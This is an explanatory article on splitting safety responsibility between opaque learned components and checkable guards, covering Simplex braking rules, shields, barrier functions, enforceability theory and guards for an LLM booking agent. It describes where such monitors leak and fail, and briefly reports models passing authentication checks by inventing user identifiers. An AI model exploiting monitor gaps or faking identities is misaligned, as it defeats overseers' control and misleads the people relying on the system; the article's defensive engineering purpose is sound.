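# Dividing safety responsibility between interpretable models and opaque learned components

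## How hybrid systems combine readable and learned parts

A hybrid AI system joins a learned component, usually a neural network, to a component whose logic people can read, such as a set of rules, a planner or a proof checker. In a simple self-driving car, for example, a neural network turns camera images into steering and speed commands, and a short braking rule compares the car's speed with the distance to whatever is ahead. When the distance is too small, the rule applies the brakes regardless of the network's commands. Dividing safety responsibility in such a system means deciding which requirements each component must meet and what evidence will show that it meets them.

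Who or what is responsible for the car not hitting anything? It helps to write the rule down. Suppose the car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow the car at a constant rate a. The rule is to brake as soon as

d ≤ vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 8 m/s², the right-hand side is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If the sensor registers the obstacle before that point and measures the distance correctly, the car stops in time however badly the network was driving. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the same rule still triggers braking at 35 metres, as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h. The rule also doesn't cover a truck that comes from the side. It therefore covers only part of the requirement, namely stopping short of detected, stationary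 obstacles straight ahead on a road with known grip. The rest depends on the network, the sensors and the people who chose the numbers.

The network is the *opaque part* of this system, a learned component whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading it. The rule is the *transparent part*, and it is also a *guard* because it checks the network's output and can block, change or replace it. Emergency braking is the *fallback*, the action the system takes when the guard rejects an output. The inequality is the *specification*, the precise statement of the requirement that the guard checks. Stopping in time is a *guarantee*, a property that holds in every case that meets the stated assumptions. The wet road does not meet them, so the guarantee does not apply there.

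### A learned controller with a rule-based guard

In the car, sensor data go to the learned controller, which proposes an action to the guard, and the guard sends commands to the brakes and steering. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It goes back to work by Sha in 2001, and according to *GURU* (2026) it has since spread to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. The guard can act in two ways, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls switching and shielding. Switching hands all control to the fallback, while shielding leaves the learned controller in charge and rejects or alters single actions. The fallback can be much less capable than the learned controller. It can simply stop, hover or drive slowly, provided that someone can prove it keeps the system safe.

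The guard also has to act early enough. A car doing 72 km/h with an obstacle 20 metres ahead is still in a safe state because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states from the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can still bring the system back without it leaving the safe region. The guard must trigger the fallback while the system is in the smaller set. According to the same paper, confusing the two sets is a common error in practice.

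A guard can fail to stop unsafe behaviour (a *missed failure*) or intervene when it doesn't need to (a *false alarm*). *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example of a false alarm, in which a car approaches a cardboard box on the road. The driving network classifies the box correctly and prepares to drive over it, but the simpler emergency system detects only an unidentified obstacle and brakes hard. A wider safety margin reduces missed failures but causes more unnecessary stops, which are dangerous if another car is close behind.

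Commercial cars use versions of this arrangement, though the parts are seldom as cleanly separated as in the braking example. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes robotaxis in which a learned model combines camera, lidar and radar data and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer verifies them. That layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It is also "AI-based", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so it is not fully transparent.

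The Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs a learned driving system with what Kani calls a parallel "classical safety stack" in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. At a conference in September 2026, Matt Cragun of NVIDIA said that an arbitration layer evaluates the trajectories from two such stacks and selects one in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Developers disagree about how much of this structure a car needs. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

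### A language model whose output a program checks

A language model can respond to a user's request with a proof, a plan or a tool call, which is a request to run another program such as a database query. A conventional program can check this output before anyone relies on it. The checker either approves the output for use or returns it to the model with the reason for rejecting it. Zheng and colleagues call this loop propose-verify-refine.

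Mathematical proof is the clearest case of this division. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses a neural network to propose steps of a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a small program called the kernel check every step. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) observes that Lean guarantees the correctness of the finished proof, while AlphaProof does not explain why it proposed a particular lemma. Nobody needs to trust the proposal for the proof to be correct, because the kernel will reject a wrong one, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains. After a rejection the model tries again, and if it keeps failing, the only result is that there is no proof. A car at 72 km/h has no equivalent fallback, because it keeps moving even when the controls are left alone.

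Retrying is harmless only if the guard never accepts a bad proposal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a guard that is a statistical test and wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. If every proposal is bad, the test's errors are independent and the system executes the first proposal that passes, the chance that a bad proposal is executed within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. A *leak* is a route like this one, by which an error in the opaque part causes harm even though the guard works as specified.

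Proof checking can also miss a model's mistakes in translating a requirement. The formal statement may be consistent and provable but not what the user meant, and the kernel will still accept the proof. Tool calls allow more undetected errors of this kind. A checker may establish that a database query is well formed and permitted, but the model may have picked the wrong tool or may misuse the result. Chiatti and colleagues describe both tool selection and the use of results as often brittle.

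### A symbolic planner fed by neural perception

In this design, a learned network first turns sensor data into symbols, such as a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. A transparent planner then reasons over the list to choose an action. Zheng and colleagues call such a list a symbolic world model. NeuroSymLand, a drone-landing system they discuss, converts its network's outputs into statements about the scene with probabilities attached. It uses those statements to reason about safety before a landing decision affects the controls.

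The planner depends on the network's list of objects and cannot check it independently. It may provably avoid every object on the list and still steer into one that the network missed. Each part therefore needs a *contract*, which states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. A perception contract might state that in daylight and dry weather, the list contains every pedestrian within 50 metres, with a position error below half a metre. The planner's contract would then include that guarantee as an assumption. Writing these contracts down proves nothing about the network, as Zheng and colleagues note, but engineers can use them to decide what to test and which conditions, such as rain, a monitor should watch for.

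Readable symbols can also have the wrong meaning. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, because the car stops either way and training never penalises the error. The error shows up when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross at red but must still stop for pedestrians.

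The braking rule can have the same weakness. If it takes its distances from the perception network that also feeds the controller, it gives no protection when that network misses a pedestrian. A fault that makes the opaque part and the guard fail together is a *shared cause*. It can come from sensors, a mistaken specification, or duplicated software, in which every identical copy contains the same design faults. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear power stations in which such faults were the main concern.

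### Readable, verified, and correct for the purpose

A person can follow how a transparent component gets from input to output, but the output can still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from collections of rules about some field. Even when each rule was reasonable, the collection could be inconsistent or incomplete and give faulty answers, which was one reason these systems declined.

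A component is verified when someone has shown, typically by mathematical proof, that it meets its specification in every case the assumptions cover. Verification does not require readability. Zheng and colleagues cite a case study in which researchers verified safety properties of an emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). A braking network that nobody can read may thus have a proof that a readable braking rule lacks. The proof also depends on the software that produced it. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system that contains a neural network, acknowledges that the solvers behind such results generally have not been proved sound, so a bug in one could invalidate the result.

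Whether a verified component is correct for its purpose depends on the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby use "validation" to mean showing that the requirements, once met, actually make the system safe. Validation cannot reach the perfect accuracy that verification can in principle, because it compares written requirements with the world. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that must read three images of handwritten digits, where the only training rule is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy the rule every time by answering 0 for every image. *Vancomycert* shows a milder form of the same gap, because the project trained its network to meet a safety specification but never evaluated how well it performs otherwise. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite American Automobile Association tests in which cars' automatic emergency braking gave some protection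 against running into the car ahead but none against side-on crashes at junctions, a result that even a flawless proof about obstacles straight ahead would not have changed.

### Why divide the work at all

Researchers can verify some networks, so a possibly simpler alternative to using a guard is to verify the driving network itself. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof has to cover every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the task as showing that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X, where f is the network, X is the set of admissible inputs and ψ is the required property. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample and tries to establish that none exists.

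According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), any verification method that always gives a definite answer will, for some networks, need time that grows exponentially with the number of the network's basic switching units. Stopping the search early without finding a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Verification tools are improving, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the current ones on speed and scale. *Vancomycert* reports that one verifier, Marabou, can handle networks of up to 68 million nodes.

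Language models pose another problem for verification because they have so many possible inputs. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of only ten pieces.

The other obstacle is that nobody can write down what to prove, and more computing power would not change that. Safety requirements concern pedestrians and lanes, but the network's input is pixels, and no known formula over pixels defines a pedestrian. Testing cannot substitute for proof when failures are very rare, either. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would take about a billion failure-free hours to support a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours.

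A guard reduces what developers have to prove. The braking rule is small, its specification is one line, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how the network drives. Wan and colleagues favor this separation because the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough) rests on the guard, so developers can retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the argument. This works only if the learned part has no other route to the actuators. Zheng and colleagues describe the same idea as a split between capability, which the learned part keeps, and authority, which it has only while the monitored conditions are met. However, a guard adds complexity and can introduce failures of its own.

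Anyone who makes or judges such a division must work out what the transparent part can guarantee and on which assumptions, which leaks remain, and how to allocate verification effort beforehand and blame afterwards. Engineers first sort the requirements, because a guard cannot check a requirement that nobody can state precisely. They then design the guard and look for its leaks, whether the opaque part drives a car, supplies a planner with symbols or writes proofs and tool calls. Once they have listed the leaks, they can calculate how often the system will still fail and where more verification would lower that rate the most. After a failure, investigators have to find which component caused it. If several contributed, they can give each a *degree of responsibility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how close the outcome came to depending on that cause alone. The remaining task is to divide legal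 liability among the developers, suppliers and operators, since the components themselves cannot pay damages.

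## Sorting requirements by what a guard can guarantee

Even a guard with no bugs can guarantee only some requirements. Suppose an airline lets a language model handle its bookings. The model uses tools to look up flights, charge cards, change bookings and issue refunds, and a guard checks each tool call before it runs. The guard can guarantee that no refund exceeds $500, but not that the model never misleads a customer. Computer scientists studying security monitors worked out much of the reason between 1985 and 2012, and their results apply to any guard that checks a system's actions while it runs.

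### Safety and liveness

The theory describes a system by its possible *runs*. A run is a complete sequence of steps, which may be infinite. A property is the set of acceptable runs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined two kinds of property.

A *safety property* says that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run that satisfies P. "Never refund more than $500" is a safety property because a refund of $501 violates it immediately, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The term covers some requirements that have little to do with safety in the everyday sense, such as "never write to a customer in capitals", and excludes some that do, such as "the ambulance eventually arrives".

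A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of events can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "Every customer who pays eventually receives a confirmation" is a liveness property. Even if a customer has waited a week, the confirmation could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a violation.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Hold the seat until the customer pays" forbids releasing the seat early and, read strictly, also requires that the customer eventually pays. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To split a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be extended to runs in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Then let L contain every run except those that are in S but not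 in P. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a run in L. If a beginning can be extended to a run in P, that run is also in L. Otherwise, none of its continuations are in S, so all of them are in L. In principle, an engineer can therefore always separate the part of a requirement that a guard might check from the part that needs something else.

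### What a guard can enforce by stopping the system

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined guards that watch a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He showed that such guards can enforce only safety properties.

A guard observes only the current run, so it must judge each run from that run alone. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow an unacceptable beginning on the assumption that later steps will correct it. The system might stop before then. The guard must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it would never intervene. Any requirement that fits these limits meets the definition of a safety property.

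Such a guard can be tiny. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, and its guard needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the system has read a file. In another example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A guard can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing without violating any safety property.

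A guard can also enforce a stricter rule than the requirement, but this causes false alarms. A guard that blocks everything satisfies "never refund more than $500" but is useless to the airline. Several halting guards that run side by side enforce all their rules together, so engineers can write one small guard per requirement. Combining guards is more complicated when they have to do something other than halt, as a car's guards must.

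### Holding back and adding actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the guard more powers by letting it suppress actions and insert its own. The guard must be *sound*, meaning that whatever gets through obeys the rule (no missed failures), and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves acceptable runs unchanged (no false alarms).

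This guard can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. One example is the rule that a system that does anything must eventually record an audit. The guard holds back every action, reports it to the system as done, and lets all the actions through once the audit entry appears. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. The method works when an acceptable run keeps returning to points where everything so far is in order, because the guard can then let the held actions through. It fails for the rule "release every seat you hold" when the holds overlap. If the agent always takes a new seat before giving up the last one, it may eventually release every seat, but at least one is always outstanding.

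Holding back an action also requires that nobody outside needs it in the meantime. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a guard cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Most of a booking agent's important actions are of this kind. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied guards that must decide before an irreversible tool call. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose acceptable beginnings the guard can recognize. His example of a rule they can't enforce is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The guard can't retract a payment once it has gone out, and blocking it would spoil runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

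### Events that a guard can only observe

A guard that works by halting the agent also can't enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits more than ten minutes" is a safety property, since a violation is visible once the ten minutes are over. But time keeps passing after the guard halts the agent, so halting can't prevent the violation. Schneider noted this exception and observed that a guard can enforce such a rule if the rule counts the system's own steps instead of minutes.

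*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes the exception by dividing events into those a guard can prevent and those it can only observe. It compares two policies. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt. The guard can enforce this policy by refusing the login, even though it cannot prevent the failed attempt or the passing of time. The second requires delivery within three time units of a request. The guard cannot enforce this policy because a clock tick causes the violation, and the guard cannot prevent clock ticks.

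A safety property is therefore enforceable only if every violation happens at an event the guard can prevent. Basin and colleagues also require that a program can decide which beginnings are still acceptable and that the system starts in compliance. Together, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. For rules written as finite-state machines, a program can test whether the conditions hold and, if so, build the guard. For some richer rule languages, no program can decide in every case whether the conditions hold.

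A guard can't prevent a collision in the last metre, just as it can't stop the clock. The braking rule therefore applies to an earlier event that the guard controls, and whether this prevents the collision depends on an assumption about grip.

### Requirements that compare several runs

A requirement about secrets raises a different problem because checking it involves comparing runs. Suppose the booking agent may read a passenger's health information to arrange a wheelchair, but must not let it influence the fares on offer. In one run, the agent quotes $340 to a passenger with a heart condition. Whether this is a violation depends on what it would have quoted the same passenger in another run, without the condition.

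*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of runs. Secrecy is one example. Another is an average response time below one second over all runs, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. A limit on the average within each run would be an ordinary property.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that use tools. In its main example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. With the same free slots, it offers slot 10 when the hidden appointment is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview, so the offer reveals the kind of appointment. A compliant assistant could make either offer, so a guard that flags one of them risks a false alarm. A guard that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm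 therefore detects none of these violations.

The team also asked nine language models to judge such runs action by action. Eight never blocked a leaking run in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked three, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and the ninth, Llama-4-Maverick, flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

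Developers who want to detect such leaks can accept false alarms, audit the system offline with paired cases, or compare runs during operation. If the model's answers vary at random, comparing them gives only statistical evidence. It is often simpler to prevent leaks by never giving the health information to the component that quotes fares, since the quotes then cannot depend on it.

### Four questions and four kinds of leak

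These results give engineers a test to apply to each requirement before building anything. Answering "no" to any of its questions leaves a particular kind of leak.

1. Can someone state the requirement precisely? If not, the guard checks a substitute, and harm that the substitute doesn't cover gets through (a *specification leak*).
2. Can the guard observe everything the requirement mentions? If not, it will approve some harmful actions because they look the same as harmless ones (an *observation leak*).
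3. Can the guard act in time? If not, the harm comes from an event it cannot prevent, or there is never a definite moment to intervene (a *timing leak*).
4. Is there a safe fallback? If not, the intervention itself causes harm (a *fallback leak*).

Even simple rules take work to state precisely. With a limit of $500 per refund, an agent can pay out $1,200 on one booking in three refunds of $400. If the airline wants to limit the total per booking, the guard must store the sum s already refunded on that booking and allow a new refund r only if s + r ≤ 500. Ray proves that a program can always determine whether a set of rules that compare such running totals with fixed limits will ever block anything. If a rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can do this for every set of rules.

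Some terms, such as "misleading" or "contains personal information", have no exact definition, so developers often have a second language model judge whether they apply. That model makes some errors, so it can't guarantee that a requirement is met. Ray tested such models on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones. With its threshold set to miss at most 10% of the malicious instructions, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

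*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives an exact condition for observation. A guard can accept all the acceptable cases and no others only if no two situations that look the same to it need opposite decisions. In the paper's example, an agent checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. A guard that reads only the record "ready" cannot distinguish the checked draft from the edited one. It could if the record named the version that passed.

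What a guard can guarantee also depends on the form in which actions reach it. *Tether* (2026) gives a rule against uploading copies of a confidential file. The rule is exact when the agent copies and writes files through dedicated tools, but only approximate when the agent types commands into a general-purpose shell, where the guard receives only text. Schneider had warned that a rule about sending messages must cover every way of sending one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

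Observations can also be false. A rule may require prior approval for every irreversible action, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such rules can depend on records that an attacker can write to. The model itself can supply false data. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models have passed authentication checks by inventing user identifiers.

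A booking agent usually has an easy fallback, because refusing a tool call leaves the booking unchanged. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short checks on tool arguments and database contents raised task success as well as safety, because they blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the data. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, lists other options, such as retrying, switching to another component or passing the decision to a person. Passing the decision to a person is a fallback only if someone qualified can answer before the deadline. If nobody does, Zabolotnii's rule is to wait or stop, and never to approve automatically.

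### Eight requirements for a booking agent and a car

The table applies the test to five requirements for the booking agent and three for the car.

| Requirement | Precise? | Observable? | In time? | Safe fallback? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: never refund more than $500 per booking | Yes | Yes, if every refund passes the guard | Yes | Yes, refuse | Guarantee |
| Agent: verify identity before changing a booking | Yes | Only if the login system, not the model, supplies the identity | Yes | Yes, refuse | Guarantee, or an observation leak if the model supplies the identity |
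| Agent: every customer who pays eventually receives a confirmation | Yes | Yes | No, a violation is never certain | Refusing later actions does not help | Timing leak |
| Agent: use health information only to arrange assistance | Yes, with effort | No, it takes several runs | Yes, before a quote goes out | Yes, withhold the quote | Observation leak |
| Agent: do not mislead the customer | No | Only in part | Yes, before a message goes out | Yes, pass the message to staff | Specification leak |
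| Car: stop before a stationary obstacle straight ahead | Yes | Yes, if the sensor detects it | Yes, given enough distance and grip | Yes, brake | Guarantee under these assumptions |
| Car: do not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van | Yes | Only once the pedestrian is visible | Not at short distances | Braking only reduces the impact | Timing leak |
| Car: never stop on a railway crossing | Yes | Yes, with an accurate map | Yes | Not if the fallback is to brake | Fallback leak |

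The identity rule is an ordering rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a guard, Agent-C, that rejects a tool call if the required authentication call has not come before it.

An engineer can often turn a "no" into a "yes" by changing the requirement or the design. The airline can have ordinary software send the confirmation as soon as the payment clears, so that sending it no longer depends on the model. The customer still depends on that software and the mail system, but engineers can test both in the usual way.

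A guard can check parts of the requirement "Do not mislead the customer." It can check that every fare in a message matches the fare in the database, and that the message doesn't describe a ticket as refundable when the fare rules don't allow refunds. These checks don't catch a message that makes only true statements but leaves out the cheaper flight an hour later. Meeting that part of the requirement depends on the model, and the evidence that it does so has to come from testing.

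To protect the pedestrian, the guard can enforce a stricter speed limit, such as 30 km/h beside parked vans. At that speed, with the same brakes and a dry road, the car stops within about 8.5 metres instead of 35. The limit protects anyone who steps out at least 8.5 metres ahead, but it also slows the car on many streets where nobody steps out.

The railway crossing shows how two guards can conflict. One guard brakes for an obstacle and stops the car on the tracks, which the other guard forbids. The solution is again to decide earlier, by entering the crossing only when the far side has room for the whole car. An obstacle could still appear in that space while the car is crossing, so the designers have to choose in advance which guard takes priority.

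### Writing the answers as contracts

Some of the "yes" answers in the table hold only under conditions, such as enough grip or an accurate map. Contracts make these conditions explicit, and the theory writes each contract as a pair (A, G), with the assumptions A and the promises G. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, in *Contracts for System Design*, treat the theory at book length. For the requirement that the car stop before a stationary obstacle when travelling at up to 72 km/h, the contracts could look like this:

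| Component | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Daylight and dry weather | Reports any stationary obstacle within 60 metres straight ahead, with an error of at most 1 metre and a latest reading never more than 0.1 seconds old |
| Guard | The sensor's promise holds, and the speed reading is correct | Commands full braking before the true distance falls below vt + v²/(2a) |
| Brakes | The command arrives, and the road allows 8 m/s² | Respond within 0.5 seconds and then slow the car at 8 m/s² |

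The sensor may be wrong by 1 metre, and by the time a reading is 0.1 seconds old, a car at 72 km/h has travelled another 2 metres. Under the contracts, the guard therefore has to brake when the reported distance is 38 metres instead of 35 to maintain its guarantee.

The composition rule says when such contracts add up to a guarantee for the whole system. Let E be the evidence about the world, R the requirement, and (Aᵢ, Gᵢ) the contract of component i. Two conditions must hold:

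- For every component i, E and the promises of the other components together imply Aᵢ.
- E and all the promises together imply R.

Every assumption must be *discharged* by another component's promise or by evidence about the world. The table fails this check because no component promises a correct speed reading. It needs a contract for the speed sensor. Without one, the guard may brake too late even if every listed component keeps its promise.

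No component can guarantee the road's grip, so that assumption needs evidence. The operator could measure grip and keep the car off roads with less than 8 m/s², or the engineers could assume only 4 m/s². At 4 m/s², the guard would have to brake at a reported distance of 63 metres, which is beyond the sensor's 60-metre range. Lowering the top speed to 68 km/h reduces the distance to about 57 metres and makes the contracts compatible again, provided that the sensor's guarantee is extended to wet weather.

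Circular assumptions can be unsafe. Suppose the sensor is accurate only below 80 km/h, and the guard keeps the car below 80 km/h only if the sensor is accurate. If the car goes too fast and the sensor fails at the same moment, both assumptions are false and neither component has broken its contract. The circularity is harmless if the car starts out slow with a working sensor and each guarantee depends only on what the other component did at earlier moments, because the guarantees at each step then ensure that the assumptions hold at the next.

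A component also needs a way to signal that its assumptions have failed. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful result as fact, for instance when its uncertainty is too high or an observation is missing. The guard's contract must specify what happens on "unknown". In Zabolotnii's scheme, an unknown result on a mandatory check blocks the action just as a failed check does, and good scores elsewhere cannot outweigh it.

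This scheme protects only against conditions that someone has thought to check. Zabolotnii tested it as a guard for a coding agent, using 124 cases that another company's language model had written without access to the rules. The guard let through 35 of the 79 cases it should have blocked. Zabolotnii attributes such failures to missing detectors, which no combination of the existing checks can replace.

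## Guarding a learned controller

A guard for a car or an aircraft has to act early enough for the fallback to work, but if it acts too early, the learned controller is rarely in control. Engineers have developed several methods for finding the right moment. Each relies on a model of how the vehicle moves, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture from the first section joins an untrusted learned controller, a trusted fallback and a guard that switches between them. The fallback is proved safe only from certain starting states, so the guard must hand it control before the system leaves those states (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, 2025).

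A guard that blocks only actions leading straight to a crash can let the system reach a state where a crash is unavoidable. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a system of three states: a start, a middle and a crash. At the start, the fallback controller stays put and the learned controller moves to the middle. From the middle, both controllers lead to the crash. The guard allows the move to the middle, and after that nothing can prevent the crash. Looking more steps ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the path from the middle to the crash could be longer than the look-ahead. In the team's vehicle simulations, guards that used this kind of rule let some vehicles get too close to each other.

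The correct rule keeps the system within the recoverable states described in the first section. A set R of states is recoverable for a given fallback if it meets two conditions:

1. No state in R is unsafe.
2. From every state in R, one step of the fallback leads to another state in R.

The guard allows the learned controller's action only if that action also leads to a state in R. Otherwise it uses the fallback for that step. The proof that this keeps the system safe is short:

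- The system starts in R, by assumption.
- Suppose it is in R at some step. If the guard allows the learned action, the next state is in R because the guard has checked this. If the guard uses the fallback, the next state is in R by condition 2.
- The system is therefore in R at every step, and by condition 1 it is never in an unsafe state.

The proof holds for any network, including one that malfunctions, because it doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions. It does require the guard to predict the next state correctly and someone to establish condition 2. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers simply assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. The guarantee is lost if these assumptions aren't verified.

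In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues add a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. The guard waits until the system is well inside R, or until a simulation predicts that the learned controller won't trigger the guard again soon. Without this delay, the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

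### Stopping for a stationary obstacle

The braking rule from the first section is a Simplex guard. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow the car at 6 m/s², and the distance reading is perfect. The guard must act when the obstacle is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres away.

The set R contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves at least this much room to stop. To verify condition 2, define the margin

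m = d − vτ − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the braking rate and τ the part of the delay that remains after the guard has commanded braking. During the delay, d falls by v metres every second, and so does vτ. Once the brakes respond, d still falls by v metres every second, and so does v²/(2a). The margin therefore stays constant until the car stops, when it equals the remaining distance. A car that begins the manoeuvre with a margin of zero or more stops without passing the obstacle.

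A real guard checks the distance at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the guard has to act at the first reading below 45.3 metres.

The proof also assumes that the road allows a deceleration of 6 m/s². The table shows what happens if the guard acts at 43.3 metres and the road allows more or less deceleration.

| Actual braking rate | Distance needed | Result |
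|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 35 m | Stops with 8.3 m to spare |
| 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | Stops with nothing to spare |
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | Hits the obstacle at 29 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 42 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 110 m | Hits the obstacle at 59 km/h |

A small loss of grip has a large effect because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. At 5 m/s² the car is only 6.7 metres short of the distance it needs, but it hits the obstacle at 29 km/h. The designers could assume 2 m/s² all year round, but the guard would then brake 67 metres too early on a dry road. They could also adjust the assumed deceleration to the weather, but the guarantee would then depend on the estimate of grip.

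### Shields computed from a model

An engineer can derive the braking rule by hand. For requirements that interact over time, a program can compute the guard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a guard a *shield*. The program needs the specification and a simplified model of the environment that lists everything that could happen after each action. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds all the states from which the shield can still avoid a violation. During operation, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system within those states. These states play the same role as R, but the developers don't have to design a fallback first, because any action that keeps the system within them can serve as the fallback.

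The team's example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, consumers draw 0 to 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres the maximum inflow could fill the tank in the three seconds before the valve can close again. Even this small problem produced a game with 602 states.

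Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield interferes as little as its model permits. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. This guarantee depends on the model being right, so it no longer applies if a burst pipe lets in 3 litres per second and the model doesn't allow for that rate. Miller and colleagues add that solving the game can take a lot of computing.

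### Control barrier functions

A shield allows or blocks whole actions. Acceleration and steering vary continuously, and a *control barrier function* lets the guard correct them by degrees. The function h measures the safety margin in the current state and is zero or positive as long as the system is safe. The guard allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the smaller it is, the more slowly it must do so. With α = 0.5 per second, a margin of 40 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1. After t seconds the margin is still at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the guard typically picks the one closest to what the learned controller wanted.

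For the car, ignoring the brake delay, the margin is h = d − v²/(2a). If u is the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

A car travelling at 20 m/s, with a = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5, may still accelerate at up to 3 m/s² when it is 93 metres from the obstacle. At the same speed, it may hold its speed but not accelerate at 73 metres, must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 53 metres, and must brake fully at 33 metres. A Simplex guard with the same assumptions would do nothing until 33 metres and then brake fully. The barrier function gives a smoother ride but restricts the learned controller much earlier. A larger α makes the intervention later and sharper.

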